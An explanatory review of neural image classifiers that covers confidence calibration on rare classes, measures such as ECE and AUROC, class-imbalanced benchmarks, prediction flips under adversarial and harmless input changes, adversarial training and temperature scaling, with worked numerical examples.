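# Sensitivity of neural classifiers to small input changes and the reliability of their confidence on rare classes

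## Basic terms for predictions, confidence and rare classes

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as photographs, recordings or texts into a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the program until its answers on labelled examples are mostly right. With each answer, the classifier gives its confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people tend to read as the probability that the answer is correct. A clinic might rely on this reading when it accepts a diagnostic network's confident answers and passes the others to a doctor.

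A neural classifier can have three faults. Its answer can change after a small input change that leaves the correct label the same. Its confidence can differ from its accuracy. For example, answers at 90 percent confidence may be right far less than 90 percent of the time. It can also favour the classes it saw most often in training over those with few examples. All three faults appear in the same few output numbers, so they may be linked. In particular, sensitivity to small changes might explain bad confidence on rare classes, or at least help locate it. Whether it does depends largely on how one measures confidence, because the usual measures are averages in which a rare class counts for very little.

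### From an image to a confidence

Take a photograph from a wildlife camera and a network with three classes: cow, deer and bobcat. The network passes the pixel values through its layers and ends with one raw score per class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

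The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 1.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 |
| deer | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 |
| bobcat | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 |

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, here cow. Its probability, 0.844, is the confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this convention, and most later work follows it.

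The margin is the gap between the largest logit and the second largest, so here it is 4 − 2 = 2. It fixes the ratio of the top two probabilities, which is exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. A perturbation, meaning a small change to the input that should leave its correct label unchanged, flips the prediction to deer only if it closes this gap. (An adversarial example is an input with a perturbation chosen to make the network err.)

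Margin and confidence usually move together, but they are different quantities. If the bobcat logit rises from 1 to 2, the margin is still 2 but the confidence drops to 0.787. If all three original logits double instead, the predicted class stays the same but the confidence rises to 0.980. Multiplying all logits by the same positive factor can therefore change the confidence, and how closely it matches accuracy, without changing any predicted class.

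### Calibration and the expected calibration error

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. In symbols, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p

One prediction cannot confirm or refute this. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, compare the situation to a weather forecast: a 70 percent chance of rain tells us nothing testable about one day, but over many such days it should rain on roughly 70 percent of them. With a finite test set hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap over the bins, weighted by bin size:

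ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the number of predictions, n(b) is the number in bin b, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. An ECE of 0 means that accuracy equals mean confidence in every bin.

Now suppose that a test produces 1,000 predictions. Of these, 980 are for a common class, with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.95. The other 20 are for a rare class, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.50. With ten bins of equal width the two groups fall into different bins, and

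ECE = 0.98 × |0.95 − 0.95| + 0.02 × |0.50 − 0.90| = 0.008

That is an excellent score, but half of the rare-class predictions are wrong, and anyone who acts on one relies on a confidence that is too high by 0.40. This large gap has little effect on the average because its weight is only 2 percent.

ECE can miss the rare class's overconfidence completely when both groups share a bin. If eight more of the common-class predictions were right (939 instead of 931), the whole bin would have accuracy 0.949 and mean confidence 0.949. ECE would then be exactly zero, even though the rare class would be as overconfident as before. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) describe this cancellation of overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. They also point out that networks make most of their predictions with confidence near 1, so one or two bins usually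 determine the score.

Real networks show the same effect, even when no class is rare. Gupta and Ramdas examined a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally frequent classes. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, accuracy almost exactly matched the mean confidence of 0.545. But within that range, predictions of one class were right about 20 percent of the time, and predictions of another about 90 percent. They therefore compute the calibration error separately for each predicted class before averaging. Across four networks, the result was often two to three times the ordinary ECE.

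ECE also treats a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy the same at every confidence level. In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) argue that this misjudges risk. When accuracy falls 0.05 below a confidence of 0.95, errors double from the expected 5 per hundred predictions to 10. The same shortfall at a confidence of 0.55 raises them from 45 to 50. They prove that a set of predictions can have an ECE below 1/N and still have an arbitrarily large overconfidence risk under their own measure, which divides each error by one minus its confidence.

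### Calibration class by class

One common remedy is the class-wise calibration error. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, define it over all the probabilities that a network outputs and not only the largest. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) sets out the steps. Take one class as positive and merge all the others into a single negative class. Sort the test inputs into bins by the probability the network gave to the positive class, and compare the mean probability in each bin with the share of inputs that really belong to that class. Repeat this for every class and average:

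class-wise error = (1/K) Σ over classes k, Σ over bins b, (n(b,k) / N) × |share(b,k) − prob(b,k)|

The formula gives every class equal weight, but within each class it still divides by all N inputs, so it does not expose the problem with the rare class in the example. Suppose there are only two classes, so that the common-class predictions give the rare class a probability of 0.05. Of those 980 images, 49 are rare, exactly 5 percent, so their gap is zero. The 20 rare-class predictions have a gap of 0.40 with a weight of 20/1,000. The error is again 0.008 for both classes.

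Nixon and colleagues note that when there are many classes, almost all softmax outputs are tiny and can also dilute the score. They suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

The fault is easiest to see when the gap is reported separately for each predicted class, without weighting the classes. The gap is then 0 for the common class and 0.40 for the rare one. However, estimates based on few predictions are noisy. An accuracy of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.11 when measured on 20 predictions and about 0.22 when measured on 5, so a large gap on a very rare class can be partly due to chance.

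The gap between confidence and accuracy on the rare class also depends on whether "the rare class" means the images that the network labels rare or the images that truly are rare. In the two-class example, 59 images truly belong to the rare class, and the network recognises 10 of them. These 59 images have a mean confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.17, a gap of 0.77. Most of that gap comes from the 49 images that the network assigns to the common class, even though its common-class predictions are calibrated as a group. Calibration describes how often predictions are correct given the network's output, so it does not guarantee that confidence matches accuracy in a group selected by true label, which the user does not know. A gap in such a group is real evidence that the network misses rare cases with high confidence, but it can also appear in a perfectly calibrated classifier.

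### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A user who wants to reject doubtful predictions needs the wrong ones to have lower confidence than the right ones. The usual measure of this ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For confidence, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

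*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) uses two imaginary stock-market models to show that a model can be well calibrated and still rank its predictions poorly, or the reverse. Model A is right 95 percent of the time and always gives confidence 0.95, so it is perfectly calibrated. But because its confidence never varies, it can't be used to find the errors, and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B is right only 40 percent of the time, and gives confidence 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. It is very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.40, but its AUROC is 1, and an investor could avoid every loss by ignoring the predictions with confidence 0.4.

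This is because calibration depends on the values of the confidences, while AUROC depends only on their order. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that rescaling the confidences does not change AUROC if it preserves their order. Such rescaling can still improve or ruin calibration. The 1,000 predictions above are closer to Model A, with an ECE of 0.008 and an AUROC of only 0.58.

Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct confidence, divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data. With three or more classes, this can change which of two images has the higher confidence, because each confidence depends on all the logits of its image. For example, an image with logits 2, 0 and 0 has confidence 0.79, above the 0.73 of an image with logits 1, 0 and −10. Dividing all the logits by 4 changes the confidences to 0.45 and 0.54, which reverses their order. *Failure Detection in Medical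 Image Classification* (2022) states that temperature scaling has no effect on the detection of errors, but this is exactly true only for two classes. Galil and colleagues tested 523 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that temperature scaling mostly improved AUROC. They also found that the network with the best AUROC was not always the best calibrated.

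Some methods that improve calibration make ranking worse. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 in several ways. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.908. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty and often improves calibration, lowered it to 0.819. Confidence was closer to accuracy on average, but it separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

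### Class imbalance and the long-tailed benchmarks

Class imbalance means that some classes have many more examples than others. HAM10000, a set of 10,015 magnified skin images from Austria and Australia, is a typical case. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) reports 6,705 images of ordinary moles, 1,113 of melanoma and 115 of dermatofibroma, a benign growth. A program that always answered "mole" would be right on 67 percent of these images and miss every melanoma. Wildlife data can be even more imbalanced. *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (Liu and Burghardt, 2026) uses a North American camera-trap collection with 48 classes, in which domestic cows account for more than half of the 3.7 million images.

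A dataset is called long-tailed if a chart of its class sizes, from largest to smallest, falls steeply and then levels off into a long, low tail. The common classes are called the head and the rare classes the tail. The imbalance factor is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, which is about 58 for HAM10000.

Experimenters cannot vary the imbalance of a natural dataset while holding everything else fixed, so much of the research uses artificially imbalanced versions of balanced datasets. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, made long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by removing training images so that class sizes shrink by a constant ratio from one class to the next. In CIFAR-100-LT with imbalance factor 100, each class is about 4.5 percent smaller than the one before. Liu, Miao and colleagues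 (2019), in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, built ImageNet-LT in a similar way, but its class sizes follow a different curve. They also introduced a grouping that many later studies use: many-shot classes have over 100 training images, medium-shot classes 20 to 100, and few-shot classes under 20.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Largest class | Smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
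| HAM10000 | 7 | 10,015 | 6,705 | 115 |
| CIFAR-10-LT (factor 100) | 10 | 12,406 | 5,000 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100-LT (factor 100) | 100 | 10,847 | 500 | 5 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | about 115,800 | 1,280 | 5 |

Networks trained on long-tailed data are much less accurate, especially on rare classes. Cui and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100 and measured an error rate of 29 percent with the full training set and 62 percent with the long-tailed version. Part of this increase comes from having less data, since the long-tailed version has only about a fifth as many images. In *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, Yuan (2026) used the same type of network with ordinary training and found an accuracy of 39.7 percent over all classes and 10.8 percent on the tail. The network was trained in batches of 128 images, and about 94 percent of the batches contained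 no images from the smallest class.

The test sets of these artificial benchmarks stay balanced, with the same number of images per class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. This is sensible for measuring accuracy, but it changes what a calibration score means. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) warns that the mix of classes in the test data can distort calibration measures. If the same two-class classifier from the running example is tested on equal numbers of common and rare images, its common-class predictions still have confidence 0.95 but are right only 54 percent of the time, because many of them are for rare images that it misclassified. Its rare-class predictions are right 94 percent of the time. ECE rises from 0.008 to about 0.37, and the overconfidence moves from the rare-class predictions to the common-class ones, although the network's output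 for each image is unchanged.

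## How a small input change flips a prediction

The size of the perturbation needed to flip a prediction depends mostly on its direction. A change designed to mislead a network can flip its prediction while being invisible to people, whereas random noise many times stronger usually does not. Everyday processing, such as saving a photograph in a compressed format, also flips some predictions.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

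Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that tiny changes to an image's pixels could make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers had expected networks that recognised objects so well to tolerate such changes. The team used a computer to search for the smallest change to each image that would produce a wrong answer. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich".

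Random changes did far less damage than designed ones. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, designed changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of about 1 per pixel made the digits barely readable, yet the network still classified half of them correctly.

Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. They then took adversarial examples made for the first network, enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, and gave them to the second, which misclassified 43 percent of them. Random noise of the same strength caused an error rate of 2.7 percent. The two networks therefore shared many weak directions.

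### The linear account

At first, researchers suspected that the complexity of deep networks was to blame. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the simplest classifiers have the same weakness. Such a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of its inputs:

logit = w(1)x(1) + w(2)x(2) + … + w(n)x(n)

Suppose each input may change by at most ε. The logit rises most if every input with a positive weight goes up by ε and every input with a negative weight goes down by ε. Every change then raises the logit, and the total rise is ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

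With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.5 and a change of 0.01 per input, each input contributes 0.005. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the contributions add up and the logit moves by 5. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the logit typically moves by 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16. The aligned change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, and the random one in proportion to √n, so the ratio between them is √n. For a standard ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, the ratio is nearly 400.

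The wildlife photograph from the previous section had logits of 4 for cow, 2 for deer and 1 for bobcat. If an aligned change adds 5 to the deer logit, the prediction flips to deer with a confidence of 0.95, higher than the original 0.84 for cow, the correct answer. A random change that adds 0.16 to the deer logit leaves cow well ahead.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers favour components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore reasoned that a perturbation calculated as if a deep network were linear should still change its prediction. They tested this on handwritten digits, allowing a change of 0.25 per pixel, which left the digits readable. One network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers.

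### Why random noise misses the weakness

A developer might test a network by adding random noise to its inputs and counting flips. This test can give a very misleading result, as Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved for a simple case. (The mathematician Desmond Higham is one of the co-authors.) An input with n values is a point in n-dimensional space, and a decision boundary separates the points that receive one label from those that receive another. Let the boundary be flat and lie at a distance ε from the input, so that the smallest successful attack has length ε. Now draw a random perturbation from a ball of radius δ around the input, where δ is at least ε. The probability that it crosses the boundary is at most

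½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For random perturbations up to ten times as long as the attack, the upper bound on the chance of crossing the decision boundary is 0.49 in three dimensions, so random noise could cross it within a few tries. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the bound falls to about one in ten million. It falls because almost every random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary, so even a long random step makes very little progress towards it.

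Sutton and colleagues then measured the effect in real networks. For each image on which an attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations and recorded whether any caused an error. For the three smaller datasets, they trained networks to separate two classes at a time, and the figures are medians over the pairs they tested.

| Test images | Attack succeeds | Of these, random noise up to 2 times as long causes an error | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
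|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The ImageNet networks look stable under noise ten times as long as an attack that causes errors on nearly every image. The CIFAR-10 figures agree less well with the theorem. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found its nearest point, 2,000 tries with noise ten times as long as the attack would almost never produce an error, but they did for 41 percent of the images. Either the boundary curves towards the image or the attack missed a nearer point on it.

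Training on noisy images does not remove a network's vulnerability to adversarial changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with two kinds of random noise, and the networks still misclassified 86 and 90 percent of adversarial digits. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Sutton and colleagues, even strong noise during training barely reduced the success of attacks, and it lowered accuracy considerably.

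Random noise is still a sensible way to measure average sensitivity. In *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran added random noise to images and measured how much the logits varied. Across many image networks, those with more variable logits also had a higher test loss, a measure that penalises wrong answers, especially confident ones. The correlation was 0.97 on logarithmic scales. Forouzesh et al. distinguish this average-case robustness from robustness to the worst possible change. Label stability is also an average-case measure, because it counts flips over a fixed list of perturbations that were not chosen to cause errors. A prediction can have perfect label stability even when there is an adversarial example very close to the input.

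### Where the linear account falls short

Taken literally, the linear account requires the logits to change at a nearly constant rate as the input moves from an image to its adversarial version. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested this in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, with a different slope in each region. The paper's method finds every region that a straight line between two inputs crosses.

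In the experiment, the line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The slopes along the way differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250 percent on average, so the slope at the image is a poor guide to how far the logits will move. It can still give a useful direction, since the attacks were calculated from that slope alone and changed the predicted class.

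The linear account explains how many tiny changes can add up, but it does not describe very well how a real network's logits change as the input changes. It also does not show that every deep network must be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a large enough deep network can represent a function that resists small perturbations, although ordinary training does not favor learning one.

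### How far the logits must move

There is an exact condition on flips that needs no assumption about linearity. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that a perturbation can flip a prediction only if

margin ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

Here Δ lists the change in each class's logit, and ‖Δ‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

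The proof is short. Let a be the class that the network predicts at first and b the class that overtakes it. After the perturbation, the logit of b is at least as large as that of a:

z(b) + Δ(b) ≥ z(a) + Δ(a)

Rearranging gives

z(a) − z(b) ≤ Δ(b) − Δ(a)

The left side is the original lead of a over b, which is at least as large as the margin because the margin is the lead over the closest rival. The right side is at most |Δ(a)| + |Δ(b)|. For any two numbers s and t, |s| + |t| is at most √2 × √(s² + t²), because 2(s² + t²) exceeds (|s| + |t|)² by (|s| − |t|)², which is never negative. With s = Δ(a) and t = Δ(b), √(s² + t²) is at most the Euclidean length of the whole list of logit changes, because that list includes both. The inequality follows.

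Suppose the margin is 3 and a perturbation changes the logits by a Euclidean length of 2. The prediction cannot flip, because the margin can shrink by at most √2 × 2, or about 2.83. In the worst case, the leading logit falls by 1.41 and the runner-up rises by 1.41, which leaves a margin of 0.17. Since this change reaches the limit, no factor smaller than √2 would work in general. A cruder argument that let each of the two logits move by the full length of 2 would give a limit of 4, which is larger than the margin and so could not rule out a flip.

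The condition rules out a flip when the change in the logits is small, but it does not imply that a large change causes one. If all three logits in the wildlife example rise by 5, the length of the change is 8.7, far above the margin of 2, but the prediction stays the same because the gaps between the logits do not change.

The inequality does not include the true label. If a network labels a bobcat "cow" with a margin of 10, a perturbation must move the logits just as far to flip this error as to flip a correct answer with the same margin. An error can therefore be very stable, so stability is limited evidence that a prediction is correct.

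### From logits to pixels

A Lipschitz constant L turns this condition into a guarantee about inputs, because the logits never move by more than L times the length of the input change. An input change of length r therefore cannot flip a prediction whose margin is greater than √2 × L × r. This guarantee covers adversarial changes as well as random ones.

The calculated values of L for deep networks are usually far too large to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues calculated a limit for each of AlexNet's eight main layers, ranging from 2.75 to 11. Each layer can stretch the change it receives from the one before, so the limits multiply to about 790,000. With a margin of 3, the guarantee would cover only input changes shorter than 0.000003, far less than the smallest brightness step in a stored image. This does not show that such tiny changes flip predictions, because the calculation assumes that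 every layer stretches the change by its maximum, which may never happen. Szegedy and colleagues noted that large limits do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small ones rule them out.

Kalita and Singh use measurements instead of a Lipschitz constant. They apply six mild changes to each of 1,000 images, which need no labels, and record √2 times the length of the largest change in its logits. They set a threshold at about the 95th percentile of these values and certify a new image if its margin exceeds the threshold. As long as new images come from the same source, the probability that an image is certified and its prediction still flips under one of the six changes is at most 5 percent. The highest rate they observed in 84 runs was 0.3 percent.

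Certifying a new image takes only one pass through the network, but often few images receive a certificate. On average 23 percent did, and for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.2 percent. The certificate also offers no protection against adversarial examples, because the threshold is based only on the six changes that the researchers measured.

### Flips under harmless changes

Nearly all classifiers receive images that a camera, program or website has slightly altered, though most never face an attacker. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) studied the effect of shifting an image by one pixel. They tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and did not search for shifts that would change the prediction. In one test, they cropped a square from each photograph, then moved the square by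 one pixel and cropped again. The predicted class changed for 5 to 14 percent of the images, depending on the network. In another, they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, which changed the prediction in 11 to 29 percent of cases.

The networks had never seen small pictures on black backgrounds in training, which may account for some of the flips in that test. The first test avoids this problem because it crops squares in the same way as the usual training procedure. Flips were less common there, but still common. The researchers also checked that the flips were not just near-ties between two classes. In the black-background test, the probability of the originally predicted class changed by 0.03 to 0.09 on average.

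These results were surprising because convolutional networks apply the same small filters everywhere in an image, so an object's position should not matter. Azulay and Weiss traced the problem to the way many layers save computation by keeping only every second position of their output. A feature that falls on a kept position before the shift can fall on a skipped one afterwards. In one of their networks, the layers together keep one position in 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the result unchanged. Training on randomly shifted images helped, but mainly for images similar to those in the training set.

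Newer networks are less sensitive to small input changes. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight turn of the camera, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and another enters. For ResNet-50, a random one-pixel shift changed the label in 5.5 percent of cases, but for 13.6 percent of images at least one such shift changed it. For DINOv2, a much larger network trained on unlabelled images, the figures were 2.4 and 6.6 percent, rising to 4.1 and 15.8 percent with shifts of up to nine pixels. Even when only the camera's direction changes, the share of images with at least one label-changing shift can be several times the rate at which random shifts change labels.

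The most recent measurements cover a wider range of changes. Kalita and Singh froze four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer for each dataset. They then applied six mild changes to 1,000 test images per run and recorded the length of the change in pixel values and the share of predictions that flipped. The table gives their averages for CIFAR-10 and for OCTMNIST, a set of small retinal scans.

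| Change | Pixel distance, CIFAR-10 | Flips, CIFAR-10 | Pixel distance, OCTMNIST | Flips, OCTMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2 degrees | 15.2 | 9.8% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Brightness raised by 10% | 19.1 | 2.8% | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| Faint random noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 2.6 | 21.9% |
| Contrast raised by 10% | 7.6 | 2.5% | 5.4 | 3.6% |
| Slight blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 6.1 | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | 9.3 | 21.7% | 0.6 | 2.3% |

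On CIFAR-10, the brightness change altered the pixel values twice as much as JPEG compression did, but compression flipped almost eight times as many predictions. In the linear account, this can happen because a change's effect depends on how well it lines up with the network's weights, and its size alone is a poor guide to that.

The dataset matters as much as the type of change. On the retinal scans, compression flipped only 2.3 percent of predictions, while faint noise, which hardly affected CIFAR-10, flipped 21.9 percent. Image size probably matters too. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and the researchers compressed them before enlarging them for the network. On STL-10, a similar set of photographs 96 pixels wide, the same compression flipped 5.1 percent.

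A flip counts as harmless only if the correct label stays the same. To check this, Kalita and Singh had a vision-language model, which relates images to text, classify 360 altered photographs. It gave the original class every time. They did not run this check on the retinal scans, where fine detail may matter to the diagnosis.

These flip rates also do not measure lost accuracy, since a flip can turn a wrong answer into a right one. They describe networks whose main layers were never trained on the dataset in question. Under the same six changes, vision transformers, a newer type of network, kept 94 to 96 percent of their CIFAR-10 predictions when their main layers were frozen in the same way, while the convolutional networks kept 90 to 93 percent.

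### Adversarial training and current robust accuracy

The main defence against designed perturbations is to include them in training. Adversarial training alternates between two steps. It first looks for the change to each training image, within a fixed limit ε, that most increases the network's loss. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss on the altered images. In symbols, it seeks

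min over θ of the average of [ max over changes d with size(d) ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + d, y) ]

where x is a training image and y its correct label. In the early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this kind of training lowered the error on adversarial digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. It also seems to smooth the network's response. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the logits of adversarially trained networks changed slope up to five times less often along a line of the same length.

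How robust a network appears depends on the strength of the attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares methods including *FTA2C*, a 2026 defence. A 34-layer network using FTA2C classified 86.4 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 60.4 percent under a simple attack and below 50 percent under the strongest ones. Researchers now generally use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that results are comparable. A public ranking called RobustBench collects these results. When AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended networks, most were over 10 percentage points less robust than first reported, according to *Auto-ART* (2026).

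Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 networks in this ranking. The main tests let each pixel value change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by up to 4 for ImageNet. The last column of the table shows how much less accurate the networks are on ordinary images, on average, than normally trained networks of the same architecture, where that comparison is possible.

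| Dataset | Networks | Mean accuracy without attack | Mean robust accuracy | Accuracy lost on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network is right on 93.6 percent of ordinary images and 75.3 percent of attacked ones. Of the 24.7 percent it gets wrong under attack, 6.4 points were wrong already and the attack caused the other 18.3. On ImageNet, the average network fails on 53.3 percent of attacked images, but it already fails on about half as many, 26.9 percent, without an attack. Low accuracy under attack can therefore come from poor recognition as well as from sensitivity to small changes, and the difference matters when comparing common and rare classes.

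Vision-language models are much more fragile unless they receive special training. The best-known example is CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images and classifies an image by finding the class description that matches it best. Broad training on web data evidently does not make a model robust, since *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy falls from 64.4 percent to 4.9 percent under attack.

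Adversarial training applied to CLIP after its original training usually uses labelled ImageNet pictures, which weakens CLIP's ability to recognise other kinds of images. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used a million images and captions from the web, similar to CLIP's original data. Their version outperformed earlier ones across 14 datasets. Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and corrects how it matches images to descriptions. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) reports an average gain of 6.7 percent from this method under a standard attack on ImageNet and its variants.

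## Why confidence differs from accuracy and how small changes move it

Training usually keeps raising a network's confidence after the network labels every training image correctly. The network still makes mistakes on new images, so its confidence on them can end up well above its accuracy. Confidence can rise without moving the boundaries between classes, so a network can become more overconfident without its predictions becoming easier to change with a small perturbation. Some perturbations change only the confidence and not the predicted class.

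### How training inflates confidence

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one image it is

loss = −ln p(correct class)

Suppose a two-class network gives an image logits of 2 and 0, and the first class is correct. The confidence is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. If training triples the logits to 6 and 0, the predicted class stays the same, but the confidence rises to 0.998 and the loss falls to 0.0025. No finite logits bring the loss to zero, so once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the logits always reduces the training loss.

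The same growth does harm on new images. Suppose the network gives its chosen class a logit of 6 and the other class 0 on every new image, and is right 90 percent of the time. Each right answer adds 0.0025 to the total loss and each wrong one adds 6.0025, for an average of 0.60. The average would be only 0.33 with logits of 2 and 0. Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent, but its loss rose because its probability estimates were getting worse.

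Confidence can change without a change in sensitivity. The boundary between two classes consists of the inputs that receive equal logits for both. Tripling all logits raises confidence but keeps equal logits equal, so the boundary does not move. The same perturbations still satisfy the flip condition from the previous section, because the margin and the logit changes both triple. High confidence is therefore weak evidence of stability unless one also knows how quickly the logits change with the input.

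Real training usually moves the decision boundaries and does not multiply every logit by the same factor. But a network's overall confidence and its sensitivity to small input changes are separate properties, and fixing one can leave the other unchanged.

### Temperature scaling

After training, temperature scaling reverses the growth of the logits by dividing them all by one number T, the temperature. With T = 3, logits of 6 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.998 back to 0.88. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The predicted classes and the boundaries between them stay the same, so every perturbation that flipped a prediction before scaling still flips it afterwards.

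To choose T, developers minimise the average loss on held-out images that the network did not train on. In the example with 90 percent accuracy, the average loss at confidence c is

−0.9 × ln c − 0.1 × ln(1 − c)

which is smallest at c = 0.9, where confidence equals accuracy. Reaching that confidence requires 6/T = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so T is about 2.73. The match is perfect only because every image in the example has the same confidence. In a real network one temperature has to serve all images and classes, so it can close the average gap and still leave a rare class overconfident.

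In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 0.055 to 0.019 for a 152-layer network on ImageNet. More flexible methods did no better on images. One of them fits a separate factor for each class but ended up with nearly the same factor for all of them. Because the classes in CIFAR-100 are equally frequent, this result does not show that one factor is enough when some classes are rare. Another method mixes all the logits together, which on CIFAR-100 means fitting about 10,000 numbers to 5,000 held-out images. It overfitted and raised the ECE to 0.255.

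### Overconfidence and underconfidence across model generations

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that larger networks were badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network with a 1998 design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was more than three times as high.

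Guo and colleagues then varied the design and training of their networks. ECE grew with the number of layers and the number of filters per layer. Batch normalisation, which steadies the values passed between layers and speeds up training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, which kept improving well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. These results fit the account of growing logits, since large networks learn all their training labels easily and small weights keep the logits small. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause.

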